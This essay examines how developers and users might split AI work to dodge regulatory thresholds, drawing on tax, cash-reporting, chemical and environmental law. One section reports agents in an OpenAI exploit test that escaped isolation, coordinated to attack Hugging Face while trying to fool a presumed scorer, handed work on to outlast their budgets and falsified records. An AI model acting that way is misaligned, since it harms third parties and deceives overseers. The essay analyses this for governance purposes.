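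OpenAI had a similar problem with an influence campaign. In 2024 it banned the people behind the campaign, and Anthropic later caught them using Claude. OpenAI connected the two cases only because Anthropic had published its findings.

The reports can't establish how common splitting is. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, which may make splitting look more common than it is. There is also an opposite bias, because a company can report split work only if it connects the parts, so the people who split their work best are the least likely to appear in the reports.

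Intent is even harder to determine. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some of the rest could have served either medicine or weapons.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed the events for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files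 and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought.

Many of the agents had an impossible task, because 30–40% of the programs in the test can't be exploited in the required way. They worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

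A test of one isolated agent would have missed at least three things about the group.

OpenAI had given each agent a limited budget, but a project could outlast the agent that began it because agents could pass work on. The agent that set up the main message board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. While the second agent was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

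Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. An isolated agent would have no reason to do that.

Agents also joined in once others had started. Of the 533 active on the board during the attack, more than 90% took part, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They generally wanted to help the other agents and thought the research would be useful. Nobody has measured how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own, so the size of the other agents' influence is unknown.

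But a good test of a single agent would have revealed much of the skill involved and the willingness to misuse it. The same agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and, a day later, the first serious weakness in the company's systems. Agents were also looking for ways to cheat before they knew anyone else was there.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but nobody tested this. A fair test would give a single agent the same total computing power as the group. In the experiments on ordinary tasks, teams usually lost their advantage when computing power was matched this way.

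The evidence has other weaknesses. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and had taken part in the attack. The agents had also made small falsifications in about 7% of their records. The broad account is probably reliable, because the messages and individual records can be checked against each other, but the details are less certain.

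About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, so the group's advantage can't have come mainly from combining different models' skills, as it did when Jones and colleagues paired a strong model with a permissive one. The copies had different information and access, and together they had far more running time than any single copy. The incident is a bigger problem for tests that run one copy of a model than for thresholds that apply to the model, because an assessor could let many copies work together and attribute what they did to the model.

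The agents weren't trying to stay below a threshold, and neither they nor OpenAI had planned for them to work together. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, before the July case.

### Developers near the compute limits

Nobody appears to have published evidence that a developer sized or divided its models to stay below a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that developers could avoid extra duties by improving models with techniques that need little additional training compute, but presents this only as a possibility.

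If developers were avoiding the European limit, we would expect unusually many models just below 10^25 FLOP and unusually few just above it. Epoch AI, which keeps a large database of AI models, names two that were just below, Yi Lightning and Meta's Llama 3 70B, which are too few to count as a cluster. Meta has also trained Llama 3.1 405B, which Rahman describes as above most regulatory thresholds, so Meta at least wasn't avoiding large models altogether.

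No one seems to have published a statistical test for clustering below either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and the data may be too poor for one. Only around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP in early 2025, and several developers disclose too little for Epoch AI to estimate their compute directly. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, and a genuine cluster below 10^25 would be spread across both sides of it. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a European Commission report, discusses the similar difficulty regulators face in estimating compute for complex designs and verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

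The absence of evidence is also a poor guide to the future, because the rules are so new. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers only months ago, and New York's law hasn't taken effect yet. Developers planned most existing models when crossing a limit had little or no consequence for them.

Even a clear cluster would need careful interpretation. Developers have commercial reasons to make several models, or smaller ones, and in a table of training compute these choices could look like attempts to avoid the law. Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A company with one model above the limit and two below it may be selling at three prices. Another may stop at 8 × 10^24 FLOP because it has run out of money or chips. A third may train separate models for code and images because its customers want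 different things.

If the EU raised its limit, developers' responses would help to tell these explanations apart. Developers that had stopped just below the old limit for legal reasons should quickly train larger models, up to the new one, while those held back by money, chips or demand would have no reason to change their plans. Epoch AI points out that regulators will have to raise their thresholds over time or cope with a large number of qualifying models.

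## How people have responded to thresholds in tax, banking and hazardous materials

Compute thresholds for AI are too new for anyone to know how developers respond to them. Some older thresholds have been in force for decades. Economists have compared companies' behaviour before and after these were introduced, and legislators have tried several ways to stop people splitting their activities to stay below them.

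### Japanese companies that divided themselves

In April 1989 Japan introduced a value-added tax of 3%. A company normally paid the government the tax it collected on its sales, minus the tax it had paid on its purchases. To spare small companies paperwork, the law let those with annual sales up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) assume that their purchases came to a fixed share of sales, 80% in most industries.

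Many companies bought less than that, so the assumption let them keep some of the tax they collected. If s is a company's annual sales and v is the share of sales that it doesn't spend on purchases, the yearly gain was

B = 0.03 × s × (v − 0.2).

In manufacturing, v averaged about 35%. A manufacturer with sales of 500 million yen therefore gained 2.25 million yen a year, or about $15,000. One with sales of a billion yen gained nothing, but would have gained 4.5 million yen a year by splitting into two equal companies.

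Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared company sizes before and after the tax and found that companies had clustered just below the 500 million yen limit. Onji's 2006 draft reports data on 13,760 companies in 1988 and 15,901 in 1990, all in business groups headed by a listed company. Japan's economy was booming, so Onji weighted the 1990 companies to match those of 1988 in age, industry, region, capital and number of workers. After this adjustment, the share of companies with sales of 400 to 500 million yen rose from 3.50% to 3.80%. The share between 500 million and a billion, where a company could split in two and have both halves qualify, fell from 13.06% to 12.41%. These shifts are small and only moderately significant, but Onji found nothing similar between 1998 and 2000, when the limit was no longer 500 million yen.

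Companies might have stayed below the limit by turning away sales rather than by splitting. To check this, Onji examined 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998. Those founded in the two years after the tax began were about 7 percentage points more likely to be below the limit than those founded before anyone expected the tax. Onji estimates that the tax caused 10.7% to 12.7% of the new group companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991.

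One trucking group founded a company in November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house of parliament. The new company had the same address, telephone number and representative as an existing one. Their combined sales were 529 million yen, which would have put a single company just over the limit.

A saving of $10,000 to $25,000 a year was enough to make groups split, though mainly the smaller ones did. Many seem to have separated their transport divisions, which already worked fairly independently, so splitting cost them little. Splitting cost the government only about 22 billion yen in 1990, or 0.5% of the tax's revenue, because most of the companies that benefited from the scheme would have qualified anyway.

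Japan had a rule against splitting, but it was easy to avoid. The tax office decided whether to count a new company together with its parent based on how the parent had financed it, who owned the shares and what business it was in. In October 1991 the government reduced the gain from splitting by making its assumptions about companies' purchases more realistic and lowering the limit to 400 million yen. Groups founded fewer small subsidiaries after that, but the decline had begun in late 1990. Onji thinks the groups had probably already split off the parts that were easiest to separate, so the reform can't explain the whole decline.

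### French companies with 49 employees

French companies take on several duties when they reach 50 employees, including a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found many companies with 49 employees and far fewer with 50. The paper interpreted this as companies choosing not to grow, and estimated that the cost of the duties was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

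Garicano and colleagues also considered whether companies were splitting into subsidiaries. The drop at 50 employees appeared even among independent companies that belonged to no group, so subsidiaries couldn't be the whole explanation. The drop was smaller when they added up the employees of each group's subsidiaries, which could mean that some groups had divided their staff. But they didn't find the surge of new companies with 45 to 49 employees that they would expect if companies were often splitting at that size.

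Later research suggests that much of the cluster exists simply because companies misreported their size. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, counted employees from social security records, which employers can't easily manipulate, and the peak at 49 disappeared. In practice, a company faced no penalty for reporting too few employees on its tax return. Whether it set up a works council depended on the size it declared, not on the more accurate count, so it could avoid the duties by misreporting, without splitting or stopping its growth.

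Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif*, a study for a French government institute, found the same difference between tax and payroll records. In the 2018 tax returns, 1,213 companies had 49 employees and only 537 had 50, but the payroll records showed no marked cluster. They found slightly more companies with 30 to 50 employees than a standard statistical pattern predicts, so the threshold may discourage some growth well before 50. They also looked for companies using subsidiaries to stay small and found no visible sign of it.

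Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and got similar estimates of the cost, because their method relies mainly on the lower number of companies at all sizes above the threshold, and less on the peak at 49. So the cost is still in dispute, but the peak is weak evidence that companies were really staying small. A cluster of AI models just below 10^25 FLOP would be similarly ambiguous if the figures were the developers' own estimates.

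France relaxed its thresholds in 2020. A company must now generally exceed a threshold for five years in a row before the duties begin, and one full year below it restarts the count. This gives a growing company time to adapt, but a company could avoid the duties indefinitely by dropping below the threshold for one year in every five. Mikayelyan and colleagues found no change in the payroll data up to 2022, but that was too early for the five-year rule to have had its full effect.

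### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer with $12,000 might try to avoid the report by making two deposits of $6,000. US law deals with this in two ways.

One response is an aggregation rule. *Aggregation*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches count together. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The rule began as an instruction on the reporting form, and the Treasury added it to the regulations in 1987, according to a notice published by FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

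The bank also has to decide who counts as the same person. *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, covers people who own several businesses. Businesses that operate separately aren't combined just because they have the same owner. But in an earlier case, the owner of three incorporated businesses regularly used money from one to pay the expenses of the others, and FinCEN has treated that kind of mixing as a reason to add their cash together. Japan's tax office would have had much more trouble combining the trucking companies, because its rule depended on legal details that a group could arrange to suit itself.

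The aggregation rule doesn't cover deposits on different days or at unrelated banks. But dividing transactions to avoid a report is a separate crime, called structuring, under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. According to FindLaw's copy of the section, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender does it while breaking another law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

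Prosecutors don't have to prove the money came from a crime. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, they now need to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

A bank applying the aggregation rule needs to know the total and who is behind it, but not the customer's motive. A prosecutor has to show motive to prove structuring, but can rely on transactions that no single bank saw together. A developer with several AI models would usually have a commercial explanation for them, so a ban that depended on motive would be hard to enforce.

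It isn't clear how much structuring these rules prevent. Structuring is still one of the most common reasons American banks report a customer as suspicious, so the rules haven't stopped people from trying. But those reports leave out people who were deterred or weren't caught.

Cash reporting is a burden on financial institutions, which file roughly 20 million reports a year. The limit has been $10,000 since at least 1987, and prices have nearly tripled since that year, so banks now have to report many transactions that would once have been too small.

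The US government has also used structuring laws to seize money that people earned lawfully. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that most of the structuring seizures it reviewed involved money from legal sources. The IRS had already said in 2014 that it would largely stop seizing such money, and Congress restricted these seizures in 2019.

### Purchases of radioactive material

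Hospitals and factories use radioactive materials that could contaminate a city if someone dispersed them with explosives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and state agencies decide who may have them. They sort quantities into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous, and control categories 1 and 2 more strictly than category 3. In particular, sellers don't have to confirm with the regulator that a buyer's licence for a category 3 quantity is valid.

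The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, has tested these controls with fictitious companies. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes three attempts to get a licence. Officials visited the sites and turned down two of the companies but licensed the third. GAO then got sellers to agree to category 3 purchases that would together have made a category 2 quantity. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a later GAO test in which investigators bought category 3 quantities from two sellers and refused delivery so that the material was returned safely. GAO concluded that a buyer might reach category 2 by combining such purchases.

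White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, replied to the earlier test by stressing that GAO had succeeded in only one of three attempts, but agreed that the combined quantity would have been more dangerous and would have required additional security measures. The problem was that each seller saw only its own sale, and the national tracking system didn't include category 3.

The NRC has fixed part of this. Since 2019, officials have had to visit every unknown applicant in person before granting a licence, which makes it harder for a fictitious company to get one. GAO also recommended that sellers confirm every category 3 licence with the regulator. NRC staff advised against this in 2017. The agency later drafted a rule requiring it, but the rule failed when the commissioners split two to two. By March 2026 the NRC had taken no further action on that recommendation, and it had postponed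 its work on making licences harder to forge.

Even if sellers checked every licence, they would learn only how much a buyer was allowed to have, so someone would still have to record how much the buyer had already bought elsewhere. Partly for this reason, GAO recommended adding category 3 to the national tracking system, but the NRC has no plans to do so. GAO's tests don't show whether anyone else has exploited the gap.

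### Chemicals on one site

The European Union's Seveso III Directive, a 2012 law on preventing major chemical accidents, sets two limits for each dangerous substance or class of substances. A site that reaches the lower limit must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing accidents. At the upper limit it must also produce a detailed safety report and emergency plans. The directive also has a formula for adding up different substances.

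If no substance reaches its own limit, the operator divides the quantity of each one, q, by the limit for that substance, Q, and adds up the results. The duties apply if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1.

Suppose a site has 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia.

| Substance | Amount on site | Lower limit | Share of lower limit | Upper limit | Share of upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 0.6 | 25 tonnes | 0.24 |
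| Ammonia | 30 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 0.6 | 200 tonnes | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | | 0.39 |

Each chemical is below its lower limit, but the total against those limits is 1.2, so the lower set of duties applies. The upper set doesn't, because the total against the upper limits is only 0.39.

The operator does this calculation separately for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. If a site has 0.6 of the limit for a substance that is only toxic and 0.6 of the limit for one that is only flammable, neither total reaches 1. The operator can leave out a substance if the site has no more than 2% of the limit for it and stores it where it couldn't start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

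The threshold applies to the whole area under one operator's control, so an operator can't get under it by moving chemicals between buildings. Neighbouring operators count separately, but the authorities must identify groups of sites where an accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or more serious. The operators of those sites must share information.

An operator can still avoid the duties by moving half its stock to a distant site. But this also reduces the amount that a single accident could release, so the lighter duties are partly justified. Distance offers no such protection with AI models, because a user can combine two models from anywhere.

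### Roads and bogs in pieces

EU law requires an environmental assessment before work begins on projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. For many kinds of project, member states can set size thresholds to decide which ones need an assessment. A developer could try to avoid the assessment by presenting a large project as several small ones.

Irish law used to require an environmental assessment for peat extraction only from 50 hectares upwards, and smaller projects had together destroyed valuable areas of bog without a single assessment. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that splitting projects must not defeat the purpose of the EU law on these assessments, and that a country must not ignore the projects' cumulative effect if they all escape assessment as a result. The court applied similar reasoning in 2004 to a section of a long-distance railway in Spain, and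 in 2008 to the rebuilding of Madrid's ring road as a series of separate projects.

This rule depends on the projects' combined effect, so it can cover unrelated peat companies that never meant to avoid a threshold. It uses no formula, so it is more flexible than the Seveso calculation but less predictable. A developer may not know whether an authority will count two projects together, and a court may decide only after the damage is done.

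### How far the comparison holds

Cash is the easiest of these quantities to add up, because $12,000 buys the same things whether it arrives in one deposit or two. Training compute is similar, as long as it goes into the same model. Chemicals are harder to add up. Under the lower Seveso limits, a tonne of chlorine counts five times as much as a tonne of ammonia, but the sum doesn't allow for substances that become more dangerous when they mix. The sum works as a rough rule because the operator knows what is on the site and the law gives a limit for each substance.

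A rule that added up capabilities across AI models could badly overstate or understate the danger. It would count the same help twice if two models overlapped, and it would leave out any danger that arose only when someone used both.

The Court of Justice avoids this problem by considering the projects' combined effects, which is closer to what a capability assessment needs. But an environmental authority can see from a map which projects affect the same bog, while an AI assessor may not know which models a user will combine.

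Larger incentives have also not always led to more splitting. Japanese groups divided themselves for quite small savings, while in France, where the duties at 50 employees were substantial, researchers found little sign of splitting, perhaps because misreporting was easier. The Japanese results may overstate how readily developers would split a training run, because a transport division works about as well when it becomes a separate company, whereas a developer that divides its training between two models gets weaker models. The results are a better guide to choices with little downside for a developer, such as which subsidiary trains a model or which product name it is sold under.

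## Properties that make a threshold resist splitting

A regulator can add up cash, chemicals and training compute, but not the abilities of AI models, so a capability threshold needs a different way of counting. Suppose a developer has four models that measure 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 of a limit, so each passes when tested alone. Whether the four should pass as a group depends on how much their abilities overlap and who can use them together.

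### Six properties

Let G be a group of systems and μ(G) the danger that a rule assigns to it, as a share of the limit, so that duties begin when μ(G) exceeds 1. As before, h(G) is the actual danger from the group. A rule that resists splitting would have these properties:

- Monotonicity: if H contains every system in G, then μ(G) ≤ μ(H). Adding a system never lowers the measured danger, so a developer can't offset a dangerous model with a harmless one.
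- Division invariance: if P and Q are two ways of dividing the same systems among products, subsidiaries or accounts, then μ(G, P) = μ(G, Q). The result doesn't depend on the labels.
- Joint assessment: μ(G) = h(G) for groups as well as for single systems. For two systems, that means including the joint term J(a, b), the danger that exists only in combination.
- Shared budget: if n units have separate limits L₁ to Lₙ, then L₁ + … + Lₙ ≤ L, however large n is. With a fixed limit for each unit, the total could reach n times that limit.
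- Full counting: for a quantity that adds up, such as compute, the total is the sum of c(k, t) over every affiliate k and every period t in a set window.
- Gradual duties: if d(x) is the cost of the duties at measured danger x, then |d(x) − d(y)| ≤ k × |x − y| for some fixed k. A small change in danger changes the duties only slightly.

Full counting also depends on which work c includes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that some earlier recommendations, such as counting only end-to-end training and excluding discarded branches of a run, would let developers omit substantial parts of their work.

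### Four models and four rules

The table applies four rules to the developer's models in three situations. In the first, the weaker models contain only knowledge that the strongest also contains. In the second, the models' dangers are unrelated. In the third, each model supplies something the others lack. The joint danger of 2.5 in the third situation is an invented figure.

| Rule | Weaker models add nothing | Dangers are unrelated | Models complement each other |
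|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model alone | All pass | All pass | All pass |
| Highest score | 0.6, passes | 0.6, passes | 0.6, passes |
| Sum of scores | 1.8, fails | 1.8, fails | 1.8, fails |
| Joint test | 0.6, passes | 1.8, fails | 2.5, fails |

The per-model test and the highest score trigger duties in the same cases, because the highest score exceeds the limit exactly when some model does. They can differ in which models the duties cover. If the strongest model measured 1.1, a per-model rule would place duties on that model alone, while a rule that rates the developer by its highest score could place them on all four.

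The sum is three times too high when the weaker models add nothing. It would also penalise a developer for selling one model under several names, since four copies of the 0.6 model would add up to 2.4. The sum is too low when the models complement each other. This doesn't change the result for all four models together, but it can for a smaller group. For example, the models at 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 0.7 and pass, even if they would measure 1.3 together.

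Only the joint test gets all three right, and monotonicity makes it less work than it seems. Four models form 11 groups of two or more, but no smaller group can be more dangerous than all four together, so one test of the full set is enough for a verdict. However, testers must find the most dangerous way of using the models together, or their result will be too low. Trying smaller groups may help them find it.

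Even a perfect joint test fails if it covers the wrong group of models. The developer could place the models at 0.6 and 0.3 in one company and those at 0.5 and 0.4 in another. Each company's sum would be 0.9, and a joint test of each company would miss what a customer of both could do. The developer could also offer two models this year, withdraw them, and offer the other two next year. This reduces the danger if nobody can still use the old models, but not if the developer has published their weights. An assessor should therefore count every model that people can still use, whenever the developer released it.

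### Which properties conflict

Making duties gradual reduces the incentive to stay just below a limit, but does little to discourage splitting a model in half. Suppose the duties start at a score of 0.8 and rise evenly to their full cost, D, at 1.2. A developer that lowers its model's score from 1.02 to 0.98 saves only a tenth of D, whereas under a single threshold at 1 it would save all of D. But a developer that replaces a model scoring 1.2 with two scoring 0.6 still saves all of D.

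If duties apply to each model separately, splitting and merging carry the same total burden only when the burden on a model, d(x), is proportional to its danger, x, starting from zero, so that d(x) = k × x. Every small model would then carry some duties, which is what thresholds are meant to prevent. Duties that rise gradually with the developer's combined total avoid this conflict. A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, takes this approach to research compute. It sets a hard cap on a developer's total, taxes use below the cap progressively, and limits each training run as extra protection against evasion.

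Joint assessment also conflicts with dividing a budget in advance. Fixed limits of 60 and 40 worked for two trading desks because their bank's risk measure was subadditive, but two AI teams with limits of 0.6 and 0.4 could both comply and still exceed 1 together if their models complement each other. A developer that knows the joint term is at most 0.3 can allocate only 0.7 and hold the rest in reserve, but it would need joint tests to establish that bound.

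Monotonicity prevents a developer from getting credit for a system that makes the others safer, such as one that monitors them for misuse. An assessor could count the monitor as a safeguard rather than a system, but would then have to verify that it was actually monitoring the others and that nobody could switch it off.

The length of the counting window is another compromise. With no time limit, a hundred harmless runs of 10^24 FLOP over ten years would reach California's threshold of 10^26, but with a short window, a developer could stay under the threshold by spreading one project over several periods.

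### Sharing out one budget

A developer with one budget for all its models has to decide how much of it each team can use. Banks face the same question with capital, because diversification makes a bank's total risk lower than the sum of its units' risks. Denault's *Coherent allocation of risk capital* (2001) uses game theory to work out how to share this reduction fairly among the units.

Let Kᵢ be the amount charged to unit i. The charges must add up to the risk of the whole:

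K₁ + … + Kₙ = ρ(all units).

No group of units may pay more than it would if it left and formed its own firm. For every group S,

the sum of Kᵢ over S ≤ ρ(S).

Denault calls this condition "no undercut". A rule that violates it gives some units a reason to separate, so a shared budget must also satisfy it to resist splitting.

Suppose the two models at 0.6 and 0.5 have overlapping abilities, so that together they measure 0.8. Assigning a share of 0.5 to the stronger model and 0.3 to the weaker one meets both conditions, but assigning 0.7 and 0.1 does not, because the stronger model measures only 0.6 alone.

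Several divisions may satisfy the conditions. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory, gives one by averaging what each unit adds over every possible order of arrival. The stronger model adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.45. The weaker model adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35. If two companies have identical models that together add two percentage points of risk, each is responsible for one point. Neither can escape responsibility by releasing its model last, as it could if assessors measured marginal risk in order of release.

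Denault recommends a related method, the Aumann-Shapley value, which increases all units together from zero to full size and charges each for the risk it adds along the way. It would assign 51.6 to each of the two independent systems that together needed capital of 103.2 under expected shortfall. The method suits portfolios because a bank can hold half of one. A developer can halve the number of people who use a model, but it is unclear what half of a model's dangerous knowledge would mean.

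Denault proves that a division with no undercut always exists for a coherent risk measure, but there is no such guarantee for AI capabilities. If the models at 0.6 and 0.5 complement each other and together measure 1.4, their shares must add up to 1.4. To avoid an undercut, the first model's share can be at most 0.6 and the second's at most 0.5, which leaves at least 0.3 unassigned.

No suitable division may exist even when every merger appears to lower the total measurement. Suppose three models each measure 0.5, any two together measure 0.6, and all three measure 1. The shares assigned to each pair can total at most 0.6. Adding up the three pairs counts every model twice, so the three shares can total at most 1.8 / 2 = 0.9, less than the 1 they have to cover.

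A shared budget can therefore be voluntary when models overlap, because the models count for less against it when developers present them together. When models complement each other, some developers will always do better by keeping theirs out of the budget, and they gain most when the models most need joint assessment, so a regulator has to require joint counting.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose making the company the unit of regulation. Their illustrative rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

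Some critics argue that duties applied to each model separately miss dangers that arise when models are used together. In one example, a developer has a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has some. Using the two together could create a serious risk that neither poses alone. These critics also doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

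Under their approach, a company would report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and would report major decisions between those intervals. Nobody would have to decide whether a modified or combined model counted as new, so the company would gain little by splitting a development into several small releases.

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that other areas of law already deal with this problem. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look at who controls a firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect attempts at evasion to be easy to notice because only a few companies work at the frontier. Their argument is convincing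 for a group with one owner but weaker for independent companies that sell each other access to their models. Weber found similar gaps in consolidated supervision of insurers.

The proposed trigger also counts each year's spending separately, so a company that spends $900 million every year never reaches it, though it spends $4.5 billion in five years. A limit on cumulative spending would close this gap, but would eventually cover companies that had grown slowly and posed little danger.

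A second objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below the spending limit. They think frontier companies would still need special rules even then, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. The limit is deliberately high to spare startups and reserve scarce government expertise for the largest developers.

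Spending is no better than compute as a measure of danger, but it is easier to defend as a way to decide which companies must examine their models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if duties began only when a developer found a dangerous property, developers would have a reason not to look for it. Developers would have the same reason to skip an optional joint test. If a company must run the test because of its size, skipping it no longer helps the company avoid the duties.

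### Capping research compute

Several proposals from 2026 would limit a developer's total research instead of its individual models. Supporters call this "pacing", or deliberately controlling how fast AI advances. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that the idea is popular but nobody has settled what it would mean in practice.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer one of the more concrete versions. It works as follows:

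1. A company logs everything that runs on its chips, with the hours used, and converts the different types of chip into a common unit.
2. AI systems and staff classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable.
3. The company publishes the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

A cap limits the share for capability research. Jobs that improve both safety and capability count in full towards the cap, as do experiments, training runs and the agents that help with them. A company gains nothing under this rule by replacing one large model with four small ones, since all the work counts towards the same total.

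The accounting could also support other limits. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on research needs such accounting, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

A percentage cap rewards merging. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses all of them for research. A 15% cap on research would cut this to 15 units. If the laboratory merged with a cloud company that used 900 units to serve customers, the combined company could use 150 units for research, so the laboratory could continue unchanged. Buying more chips to serve customers would also raise the amount of research allowed. A fixed cap on research compute would avoid both problems but would not adjust for company size.

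Dean and Larsen admit that their basic audit could not verify a slowdown if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for research might actually be using 21%, 40% more than the cap allows. Auditors would also need to know about computing outside the company and recognise capability research labelled as something else.

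In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive rise in AI capability by a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. Cutting compute also slows progress less than proportionally. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the research compute would progress through this period about six times more slowly, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8.

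*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a cap on capability research is necessary. In its economic model, a regulator can take extra compute for safety research from customers instead of from capability research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% under full-speed development to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. The effect of safety research is also an assumption, but the comparison suggests that a minimum for safety research could achieve much of what a cap would.

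Another option is to make companies wait several months before they use a new model for AI research. The wait applies to each model, so a company could still run very large numbers of older models together. A compute cap limits this but lets the company use its newest model immediately. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine them.

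In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss limiting the risk itself, for example with a rule that each company must create less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. They think a well-run version would be ideal because it would reward safer methods directly, but risk estimates are subjective and a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

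Such a limit covers all of a company's models together, but applies separately to each company and each month. A company with a 1% risk each month has an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If five companies are at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within the year is about 45%. To limit the danger to the public, a regulator would have to set one annual risk budget for the industry and divide it among the companies.

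### Limiting pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limiting how well a model can learn to predict text in pretraining, its first stage of training. The limit would be a minimum loss, a measure of prediction error that can also be expressed as perplexity. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss can serve as a common measure of progress across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the main proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people could better understand and monitor AI.

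A loss limit has an advantage over a compute threshold, because a developer that trains more efficiently reaches the loss limit sooner, even though it uses less compute. This advantage matters more now because most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Those models fall below California's compute threshold without any splitting.

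Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

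| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually gives a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same pattern over a longer period, since GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years after GPT-4 but had about the same pretraining loss. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many laws rely on the assumption that larger pretraining is the path to more capable AI.

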